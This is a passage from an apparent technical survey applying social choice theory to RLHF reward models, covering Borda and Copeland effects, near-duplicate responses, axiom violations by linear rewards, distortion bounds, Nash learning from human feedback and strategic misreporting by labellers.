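This first-order condition means that the average win rate the model predicts for y equals y's actual average win rate, Σ D(z)·P(y, z). The actual rate is the Borda score of y, the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a randomly drawn response.

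It remains to show that one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward. Let f(t) = Σ D(z)·σ(t − r(z)) be the average win rate that the model predicts for a response with reward t. The first-order condition becomes Borda(y) = f(r(y)), and f is strictly increasing because every term in the sum rises with t.

Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

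Suppose the three stakeholders from earlier rank responses A, B and C as they ranked the policies. Two of the three prefer C to A, two prefer C to B and two prefer A to B. The best-fitting scores are 0.47 for C, 0 for A and −0.47 for B.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 67% | 61% |
| A over B | 67% | 61% |
| C over B | 67% | 72% |

The model's win rates are slightly wrong for every pair of options, but each option's average win rate is correct. C, for example, wins 67% of its comparisons on average in both columns.

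In the ideal case, reinforcement learning then multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(β·r(y)), where β is larger when the penalty for departing from the starting model is weaker. C's odds relative to A rise by a factor of 1.6 with β = 1 and about 108 with β = 10. A response that the starting model almost never gives can remain rare even if it has the highest Borda score.

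### Broad acceptability, intense minorities and majority labels

Suppose 55% of annotators rank a frank reply first, a diplomatic one second and an evasive one third. The other 45% rank them diplomatic, evasive, frank.

| Reply | Average win rate | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 55% | 2 |
| Diplomatic | 72.5% | 1 |
| Evasive | 22.5% | 0 |

A majority ranks the frank reply first, but Bradley-Terry training gives the diplomatic reply the highest score because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Critics of the Borda count object that it helps bland options beat distinctive ones.

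Win rates are also a poor measure of how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total, and leaving the information out benefits each of them by 1 point but harms each of the other 20% by 10 points. Replies without it win 80% of comparisons, although they make users worse off by 1.2 points on average.

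In this example, the reward model is not given the annotator's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context, and it need not be about the annotator. In one data set from the AI company Anthropic, annotators judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. A reward model trained on both combines the two criteria by the Borda count, as it would combine two groups of voters. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, so that a wide spread reveals a conflict. On the Anthropic data, penalising responses with a wide spread made the reward model much less likely to score harmful replies higher when prompts were designed to get around safeguards.

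Developers sometimes collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This replaces every P(y, z) above one half with 1 and every one below with 0, which discards the difference between a 51% majority and a 99% one. The derivation still holds, but the average win rate is now the share of majority contests that a response wins. This data-cleaning step therefore changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, and the frank reply comes first.

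### Near-duplicate responses

As policies D and E showed, Borda scores depend on which options are in the pool. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, so A wins when these are the only two options. Now add B′, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below it.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against B′ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
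| B′ | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

B now has the highest score, although annotators' views of A and B have not changed. This could easily happen in RLHF, because the language model writing the candidates tends to produce many paraphrases of the same few answers.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, proposes giving less weight to responses that are similar to many others. An embedding model maps each response to a point in space, and a response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. The training objective multiplies each comparison's term by the weights of both responses. The paper proves that, with these weights, adding a copy of a response changes the learned scores by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough to the original.

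The proof assumes that annotators choose almost at random between near-copies, which is not true in the example with B′. With weights of ½ for A and ¼ each for B and B′, and each response counted as tying with itself, B still scores higher than A, 0.575 to 0.55. The assumption needs checking because people who compare two nearly identical responses may consistently choose the one without the typo.

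The repair does work when copies tie. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. A wins with an average of 60%, compared with 57.5% for B. Adding a copy of C to the pool raises B's average to 63.3%, above A's 60%, because B's 75% against C now counts twice. Letting C and its copy share a single weight restores A's lead.

To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, romance had the highest average reward until near-copies were added to the data, after which art did. With the weighted method, adding them hardly changed the averages. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does in real data.

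The weights also depend on the chosen measure of similarity. If an embedding places "this drug is safe with alcohol" close to "this drug is not safe with alcohol", the method treats opposite answers as near-copies. Halpern and colleagues conclude that, with the repair, developers have to specify when two responses count as close instead of finding duplicates.

### How a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

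Bradley-Terry training respects unanimity when each response's score can be set independently: if all annotators have consistent rankings and prefer y to z, then y gets the higher score. A real reward model has to score responses that were not in its training data, so it calculates scores from features that many responses share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of a response's features. A reward model has this form if its developer keeps a language model's internal features fixed and trains only a final layer. Ge and colleagues proved that training with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of convex losses, can then score z above y even when every annotator prefers y.

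The proof uses six responses, but four are enough. In the example below, each response has two features. Annotators 1 and 2 weight the features by (1, 2), and annotator 3 weights them by (−1, 0). Every annotator compares every pair and always picks the response they value more.

| Response | Features | Value to annotators 1 and 2 | Value to annotator 3 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
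| b | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three annotators prefer c′ to c, but the fitted weights, about (0.33, 0.21), rank c′ below c. This happens because the same two weights must fit all the comparisons. The annotators split two to one on each of the other five pairs, and the best fit gives each of those pairs a moderate score gap to match. Ranking c′ above c would require the second weight to exceed the first, which would worsen the fit on the disputed pairs. It would also leave such a small gap between c′ and c that getting their order right would hardly reduce the loss. If each option's score were a free parameter, training could raise the score of c′ alone.

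*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares training the reward model to spending a limited budget. When comparisons disagree, training penalises large reward gaps in either direction, which limits the size of the weights. Comparisons that are frequent, or between responses with very different features, have the most influence on the weights.

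The example also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to rank every pair as the majority does whenever some available reward can. Weights of (1, 2) would match the majority on every pair.

The reversal in the example is only 0.001 points and would barely affect a policy. The theorem concerns the order of the scores and does not show how large such errors are in practice. Perfect agreement is rare among many annotators, but Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles that guide comparisons, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A reply that is less helpful and more toxic than another should not get a higher reward. The additive models with non-decreasing marginals described earlier guarantee this, but they need a score for each response on every criterion.

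### Attempts to enforce the axioms

Majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, any rule based only on the majority winner of each pair can violate unanimity. Sometimes no linear reward can reproduce the majority's ranking, so the rule has to reverse at least one pair. A majority label is the same whether the preference was narrow or unanimous, so the rule may reverse a pair on which everyone agreed.

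The rule proposed by Ge and colleagues fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it goes through the remaining responses in order of Copeland score and takes the first that some linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. A linear programme checks whether such a reward exists. The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, provided a linear reward can represent each annotator's ranking.

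Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. For linear rewards, they show that training respects unanimity, even for responses outside the data, if the differences in features between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and some further assumptions hold. Majority consistency can still fail under these conditions. Real comparisons are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but the result suggests that a developer could reduce violations by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

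*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) takes the data as given and measures how far a linear reward is from satisfying the axioms. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible strict rankings. The paper therefore adds a separate correction to each response's score and uses a linear programme to find the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and the majority conditions. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method ignores enough of them to break the cycle.

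These corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a developer cannot use them to score new ones. A second programme therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, and the developer deploys that part alone. On a data set of human judgements with separate labels for each annotator, the linear part had 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model. Some of the remaining violations may be unavoidable for any linear reward.

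Other researchers change the loss to imitate a different voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes a smooth version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. The loss for each comparison is σ(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the score of the response the annotator preferred minus the score of the other response. For a small τ, this is close to 0 when the model agrees with the annotator and close to 1 when it disagrees, so the total approximately counts disagreements. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss is not convex, so training can get stuck at a poor solution.

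They also propose a "Soft Copeland" loss, but their proofs do not establish that it implements Copeland's rule. One theorem shows that the loss recovers the majority's choice for a single pair, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training also does. Another shows that a limiting version of the score counts a response's wins, but under the learned reward rather than among annotators. In its sharpest form, with a negligible penalty on large score gaps, the loss adds a fixed amount for each disagreement, and the sum over all pairs is Kemeny's objective.

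### Richer features and majority cycles

Any single score produces a ranking, so no reward model can reproduce a majority cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this limit interacts with a reward model's features. They divide the model's excess loss over a predictor that knows every P(y, z) into an embedding loss, which comes from features that fail to distinguish responses, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no score can reproduce, or "rationalise".

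In their example, two thirds of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃ and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. The responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature must give y₁ and y₃ the same score, so it predicts an even split between them. A model that uses both features can give all three different scores, but to match these majorities it would have to score the preferred response in each pair ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the other. These differences would add up to 2.08 around the cycle, whereas score differences around any cycle must add up to zero.

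Both models do best by predicting 50% for every pair, which gives an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison. This loss is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two. Using two features makes a disagreement visible but doesn't reduce the total loss.

Dong and colleagues tested the decomposition on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers. As they added dimensions to the features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. With unlimited data and an unrestricted scoring function, extra features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because the model can ignore them. The intermediate optimum must therefore come from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scoring function, and not from cycles alone. Developers can still use the decomposition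 to tell whether better features could reduce the loss or whether the remaining error comes from conflicts between annotators.

### The defence based on single labels

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many axioms. They argue that the usual way of collecting labels prevents some of the violations. Labels are expensive, so developers normally pay for only one per comparison. If exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses, every P(y, z) in the data is 0 or 1, and the Borda and Copeland rankings coincide. Training with free scores then satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires a response that beats every other by majority to come first.

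However, the "majority" in this result is the one person who labelled the pair. Suppose that a different random annotator labels each pair of the frank, diplomatic and evasive replies, and that the population prefers the frank reply to each of the others by 55% to 45%. The frank reply should then win under Condorcet consistency.

| Labels in the data | Probability | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
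| Diplomatic wins both its comparisons | 45% | Diplomatic |
| Frank wins both its comparisons | 30% | Frank |
| Each reply wins once | 25% | Three-way tie |

Training picks the diplomatic reply more often than the frank one. When annotators are chosen at random, the expected number of comparisons a reply wins is proportional to its Borda score in the population. Collecting single labels therefore adds noise to the Borda count but doesn't make the result follow the population's majority.

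The assumption that every pair has a label is more realistic for some data sets than for others. Xiao and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which each labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives a comparison for every pair. But all the comparisons from one ranking come from the same person. If that person has a consistent ranking, the frank reply comes first 55% of the time, because the result is the preference of a randomly chosen labeller.

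The proof also assumes that each response's score can vary independently. Real reward models share parameters across prompts, and different people label similar prompts, so the model probably averages their judgements. This again brings its behaviour closer to the Borda count for a whole population. A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that annotators largely agree on many tasks, and when they do, most voting rules give the same result.

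Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement with majority conditions is "largely incidental". They suggest that developers who collect several labels per pair in future could train on the majority's choice instead. This method satisfies unanimity and the majority conditions if scores are unconstrained and every annotator has ranked all the responses. They say its main limitation is that it needs many more annotators and much more data.

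They also question whether a system that can vary its answers should aim for a single winner. One alternative is to give each group's preferred response in proportion to the group's size. In the example, the system would give the frank reply 55% of the time and the diplomatic one 45%. Converting the whole population's Bradley-Terry scores into probabilities in the standard way gives 33% frank, 55% diplomatic and 12% evasive, although nobody ranks the evasive reply first.

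### Differences between reward learning and an election

The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the known defects of voting rules as failure modes of alignment. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) urge more caution because reward learning differs from an election in several ways.

| | Election | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | All possible prompts and responses |
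| Ballots | Often a full ranking from each voter | A few comparisons from each annotator |
| People | The voters themselves | A sample that may not represent the users |
| Result | One or more winners | A score for any response, including new ones |

These differences affect how the theorems apply. The Borda result covers only responses in the pool, so it does not establish how a trained model will score a new one. Ge and colleagues' rule guarantees unanimity only among the responses it ranks, but the trained policy will mostly produce others. A guarantee would also have to cover people who were not annotators. Some conditions matter much less in this setting. For example, avoiding ties is important when choosing a president but not when scoring millions of responses.

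Dai and Fleisig therefore restate several axioms to cover unseen responses and a whole population. In their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population values one response more than another by at least some margin, its reward must exceed the other's by at least that margin. This version ignores trivial preferences, such as the one for c′ over c, but it requires everyone's values to be on a common scale.

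Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency changes the original more than they suggest. It requires the reward to favour a response whenever people's average valuation of it is higher by some margin, which they describe as capturing majority preference. But the average can favour the minority's choice, as it does in the Pell Grant example, and their condition would then favour that choice too, as a utilitarian sum would. Applying the condition therefore requires knowing how strongly people hold their preferences, which a single comparison from each person does not show.

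## How much welfare is lost when only comparisons are observed

People choose more consistently between two responses when the difference matters more to them, so comparisons carry some information about intensity, but pooling them loses part of it. Suppose each person values every response between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley-Terry model:

P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η(u(a) − u(b))))

The choice precision η measures how closely choices follow utility. With η = 4.39, someone who values one response 0.25 more than another picks it 75% of the time, and a gap of 0.5 raises this to 90%.

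| Population | Prefer a | Prefer b | Indifferent | a's share of choices | Total utility, a minus b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 people, by 0.5 | 36 people, by 0.25 | 44 people | 49% | +1 |
| Second | 48 people, by 0.25 | 52 people, by 0.25 | None | 49% | −1 |

In the first population, a receives 18 + 9 + 22 = 49 of every 100 choices. In the second, it receives 36 + 13 = 49. A developer with unlimited anonymous comparisons would see the same 49% in both cases, so could not tell which response has the higher total utility.

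This happens because the choice curve flattens as the utility gap grows. Doubling the gap from 0.25 to 0.5 raises a response's lead over chance from 25 percentage points to only 40. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that the problem arises for any nonlinear link between utility and choice.

### Distortion

The distortion of a rule measures how bad its choice can be. Let W(π) be the average utility that policy π gives the population. For a rule f with unlimited comparisons,

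distortion(f) = the largest value, over all populations, of [highest achievable W] / [W of the policy that f chooses].

A distortion of 1 means that no welfare is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derived bounds for rules that learn from Bradley-Terry comparisons. The bounds depend on the quantity

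k = (η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below k.

| η | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | k, the best possible guarantee | k², the upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.595 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
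| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column applies to a policy that always gives the Borda winner. Bradley-Terry training approaches this policy as the penalty for leaving the starting model goes to zero. For large η, the policy's worst case grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes on language models, so its top-ranked model may not give users the most utility on average.

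More precise choices make the guarantee worse. When people make many mistakes, their frequency shows how much people care. Someone who never makes mistakes picks the better response every time, whether the difference is trivial or enormous. In the limit of no mistakes, classical results for voters who report only rankings apply, and the distortion of the Borda count is infinite. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that even the best classical rules have a distortion that grows with the number of candidates. If utilities are linear in a response's features, the bound can depend on the number of features instead, so adding duplicate responses does not weaken it.

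### The population behind the lower bound

Gölz and colleagues prove the lower bound with a population in which every pair of responses ties. When η = 4.595, about 4.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.02. The minority almost always picks the special response, and the majority picks the alternative about 52.3% of the time, so the special response wins half its comparisons. The other responses also tie with each other.

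The special response has an average utility of 0.045, compared with 0.019 for any other, a ratio of 2.34. But the data are the same whichever response is special, so no rule can use them to identify it, and with many responses a rule will almost always select a different one.

In this unusual population, nearly everyone gets almost nothing from every response, and the ratio depends on that. If everyone gained an extra 0.5 from whatever response they received, their choices would stay the same but the ratio would fall to 1.05. As with the heart-allocation ratios, the ratio depends on where the utility scale starts, which we cannot learn from comparisons. It is most informative when zero has a clear meaning, such as a reply that is useless to the person.

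### When the comparisons cover the wrong responses

RLHF can do much worse than the Borda bound if the trained policy must stay close to its starting model. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve response c, but the starting model almost never produces c, so the trained policy must in practice choose between a and b.

| Group | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
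| 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With η = 4.595, b beats c in 4.9% of comparisons and a beats c in 4.4%. The reward model therefore scores b above a, and the policy shifts towards b. But the average utility of a is 0.19, almost five times that of b, which is 0.04. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with η.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those the starting model produces. Without this mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits how extreme a reward can be has distortion that grows only in proportion to η, the best possible rate. This is a practical reason to collect comparisons on the current model's own responses instead of reusing data from an older one.

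### Condorcet cycles and maximal lotteries

Social choice theorists call a cycle of majority preferences a Condorcet cycle. A reward model's scores must disagree with at least one preference in the cycle, whereas a maximal lottery assigns a probability to each response.

The margin M(x, y) is the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. Suppose the margins are 0.2 for a over b, 0.4 for b over c and 0.6 for c over a. The maximal lottery gives a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6. Its average margin against each response is

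- against a: 1/2 · (−0.2) + 1/6 · 0.6 = 0
- against b: 1/3 · 0.2 + 1/6 · (−0.4) = 0
- against c: 1/3 · (−0.6) + 1/2 · 0.4 = 0.

No response beats the lottery on average, so no mixture of responses does either. When three responses form a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which here gives probabilities in the ratio 0.4 : 0.6 : 0.2.

Margins this large are possible only if some people's own answers are cyclic. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so margins from consistent rankings sum to at most 1, whereas these sum to 1.2. Halving all three margins removes the need for cyclic answers and leaves the lottery unchanged.

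A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. Such a lottery is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each pick a response and the payoff is the margin, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists.

A maximal lottery always selects a response that beats every other by majority, so it does not assign probability in proportion to support. In the earlier example with frank, diplomatic and evasive replies, it would give the frank reply every time, although 45% of people rank it last.

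### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to whole policies. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case chance of producing the preferred response against any rival policy:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π ≻ π′).

The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of this game, not to Nash welfare. In practice, developers also penalise both players for moving away from the starting model.

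Gölz and colleagues prove that this method has a distortion of exactly k, the best possible guarantee, however the comparisons were sampled and however close the policy must stay to its starting model. The proof replaces the curved choice probability with a straight-line bound. For η = 4.595, any person's choice between x and y satisfies

P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ 1.149·u(x) − 0.49·u(y).

Now let x come from the Nash policy and y from the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any permitted policy, so the left side averages at least zero, and so must the right side. The best permitted policy's average utility is therefore at most 1.149/0.49, or about 2.34, times the Nash policy's.

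The guarantee has drawbacks. Two users who ask the same question may get conflicting answers by chance, and when majority preferences form a cycle, a majority would have preferred some other response to whichever one is drawn. Training is also harder. A linear programme can find the lottery for a short list of responses, but for a language model the developer has to train the policy against versions of itself, which keep changing.

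Near-duplicates can also change the result. Exact copies of a response do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that approximate copies can shift the lottery however close they are. Suppose b beats a by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the lottery always selects b. Now add a′, a paraphrase of a. If a beats a′ and a′ beats b, both by 50.1% to 49.9%, the three responses form a cycle with equal margins and each gets a probability of 1/3. The answer that a and a′ share, which was never selected before, is now selected two thirds of the time.

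### Distortion in measured preferences

The bound also improves when people broadly agree. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare giving a group the best single lottery with giving each member their own favourite response. If the difference in average utility is g, a policy that no permitted lottery beats within the group loses at most (k − 1)·g. Suppose the best single lottery gives a group 0.80 on average and individual favourites would give 0.85, so g is 0.05. With k = 2.34, the loss is at most 0.067 and the distortion is at most 1.09.

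They also measured distortion directly, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. The learning methods were given one simulated comparison per person, in which the person always chose the coffee they had rated higher. At that level of precision k is infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee. For each method, the researchers recorded the distortion in the group it served worst, out of six overlapping groups such as people of a certain age or people with children.

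| Method | Average distortion in the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 |
| Coffee chosen uniformly at random | 1.12 |
| Nash-style learning that uses group membership | 1.08 |

These losses are small, but they could hardly have been large in this test, because every method had to stay fairly close to random choice, which itself did well. The order of the methods is more informative than the size of the losses. Nash learning raised average utility across the population compared with random choice but lowered it for several groups, because its guarantee applies only to the population as a whole.

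The method that uses group membership learns one lottery per group and blends these lotteries for people who belong to several groups. In a second test, with six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", it scored 1.07, against 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice. The ratings in this test came from a language model playing different personas, so they are weaker evidence about people.

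### What a second answer from the same person adds

Egalitarian objectives depend on how utility is spread across people, which is even harder to infer from single comparisons than average utility is. An even split between two options can mean either that people are indifferent or that they strongly disagree.

We can tell such cases apart with a second comparison from the same person. Suppose chatbot replies vary in length and in whether they contain jokes. People in one population disagree only about jokes, and people in the other disagree only about length, with an even split in each.

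| Question | Split over jokes | Split over length |
|---|---|---|
| Long with jokes, or short without? | 50% each | 50% each |
| Short with jokes, or long without? | 50% each | 50% each |
| Share who pick the reply with jokes both times, or neither time | 100% | 0% |

The two questions give the same results in both populations when analysed separately. Linking each person's answers shows that adding jokes would divide the first population but not affect the second. The developer can link answers without identifying anyone, but preference data sets often discard the record of which answers came from the same person.

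Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, that everyone's vector of weights has the same magnitude, and that the developer can ask about any direction in the feature space. One comparison per person then identifies the average utility of every response, but not the variance in utility across people. Two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of preferences, as does one graded comparison, in which people respond only if their preference is strong. With that distribution, a developer could maximise average utility minus a penalty for its standard deviation, or approximate Nash welfare.

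The first of these results is consistent with the example of the two populations with 49%, because it relies on the assumption about length. That assumption gives everyone the same overall strength of preference, so people who care little about one feature must care more about others. Without some such assumption, we cannot tell from comparisons that one person cares more than another about everything.

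More data also helps only if the rule uses it. With two or more comparisons per person, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound still holds for every rule that rarely selects a response that loses to all others by majority. When their population is adjusted slightly to break the ties, that response has the highest average utility, so a rule can select it only by going against the majority in every comparison between it and another response.

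Another option is to ask for the best of three responses. Halpern and colleagues' survey cites a proof that, under suitable conditions, these choices identify preferences essentially completely, while pairwise choices do not.

Response times take no extra work to collect and may indicate how strong a preference is, since people tend to decide faster when they prefer one option strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to alignment. In an experiment on a question about vaccination, *Time is Knowledge* (2024) used response times to predict the share of people who would choose an option when they had to make an active choice. The prediction of 33.8% was closer to the actual share than the 32.3% from simple averaging or the 31.5% from a third method. The researchers first had to adjust for each person's general response speed. For chatbot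 replies, a developer would also need to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading.

### Keeping several reward models

A developer can also train an ensemble, a set of reward models with weights that sum to 1, instead of reducing the comparisons to one score. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) do this in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of annotators who do. For example, three equally weighted models with the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b reproduce a cycle in which two-thirds of annotators prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a.

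A small ensemble can be nearly calibrated for the same reason that a small opinion poll can be nearly accurate. If the ensemble consisted of the rankings of 25 randomly chosen annotators, the share of them preferring one alternative to another would estimate the population's share with an expected squared error of at most 0.01, however large the population. Finding an exactly calibrated ensemble from the pairwise shares is NP-hard, so Halpern and colleagues add models one at a time, training each on the disagreement that the earlier ones did not reproduce.

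On four data sets, ensembles of two to four models matched annotators' splits better than any single model that picks one side in each comparison. This is a weak test, because on a 60–40 split such a model is off by at least 40 percentage points. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts a percentage, so it could come much closer.

Calibration does not determine which ensemble is right. Each of the two ensembles below has two equally weighted models and matches a population that is evenly split on every pair.

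| Ensemble | Ranking of first model | Ranking of second model | Responses ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a, b, c | c, b, a | a and c |
| Second | b, a, c | c, a, b | b and c |

If the chatbot picks a model at random and gives the response that model ranks highest, it never gives b under the first ensemble and never gives a under the second. We cannot tell from pairwise shares which ensemble is closer to what people think, but we could if annotators picked the best of the three responses.

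The developer must also decide how to use the ensemble. The chatbot could show several answers, merge them into a consensus statement, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. These options affect minorities differently. A merged answer may drop a view found in only one model's answers, while random selection sometimes gives that view to users who reject it.

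Some models in a calibrated ensemble may represent views that most annotators find unacceptable. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the most extreme models with a limited loss of calibration. However, the developer cannot tell from the pairwise shares whether such a model reflects a harmful view or a legitimate minority view.

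## Strategic reporting and limits on harm to individuals

The analysis so far has mostly assumed that people report honestly. Suppose a developer asks the three stakeholders for their returns from policies A, B and C and deploys the policy with the highest total. Honest reports give totals of 18, 12 and 17, so A wins and stakeholder 3 gets 1. If stakeholder 3 claims that C is worth 8 instead of 6, C wins with 19 and stakeholder 3 gets 6. Stakeholder 1 can then claim that A is worth 12, which raises A's total to 20 so that A wins again, and the exaggeration can continue without limit.

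Rescaling reports to run from 0 to 1 limits exaggeration but does not remove it. Suppose one person values three options at 1, 0.5 and 0, and another values them at 0.3, 1 and 0. The second option has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.3. If the first person claims to value the second option at 0, the first option wins by 1.3 to 1. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, and neither of these rules is strategyproof.

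People can exaggerate through comparisons too. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two labellers and two features. Labeller 1 values only the first feature and labeller 2 only the second. Reply a has features (0.5, 0.5) and reply b has (0.75, 0), so reply a wins with a total utility of 1 to reply b's 0.75. If labeller 1 answers as though the second feature were as bad as the first is good, reply a's total falls to 0.5 and reply b wins. Labeller 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeller 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

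A single labeller can do much more damage than this. Suppose nine of ten labellers each gain 1 from reply a, while the tenth gains only 0.01 from reply b, which is full of emoji. If the tenth reports a gain of 10, b wins by 10 to 9 and total utility falls from 9 to 0.01.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Using rankings instead of utilities does not solve the problem, as the run-off election at the start showed. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule that picks one option from people's rankings, without using chance, has at least one of three defects:

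- someone can sometimes gain by misreporting
- one person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes
- at most two options can ever win.

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extends the theorem to rules that produce lotteries. One strategyproof rule draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of rules in which either only one person's ballot counts or only two fixed options can win.

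For policies A, B and C, both of Gibbard's rules happen to choose A a third of the time and C two thirds of the time. If the list also includes D and E, the second rule pairs them with each other in one draw in ten, and D then wins although everyone prefers B. With three or more options, requiring that an option never wins when everyone prefers another leaves only random dictatorship, which draws one person, with probabilities fixed in advance, and follows that person's preferences. Asking people for utilities instead of rankings adds no further rules.

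Random dictatorship cannot select a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose two people each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third option at 0.9. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each of them 0.5 on average, although both would get 0.9 from the third option. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule that always avoids such losses must be an ordinary dictatorship.

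### One vector for a model's effects on everyone

These theorems assume that people may rank the options in any order. More rules are strategyproof if preferences have a simpler structure. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a system that chooses between two answers to each of many questions. Every answer has a fixed list of features, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features.

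For question z, let q(z) be its share of all questions, p(z) the probability that the model gives the first answer, and α(z) the first answer's features minus the second's. If θₙ is person n's vector of weights, the first answer is worth θₙ · α(z) more to them than the second. Their average welfare, compared with choosing every answer by tossing a coin, is

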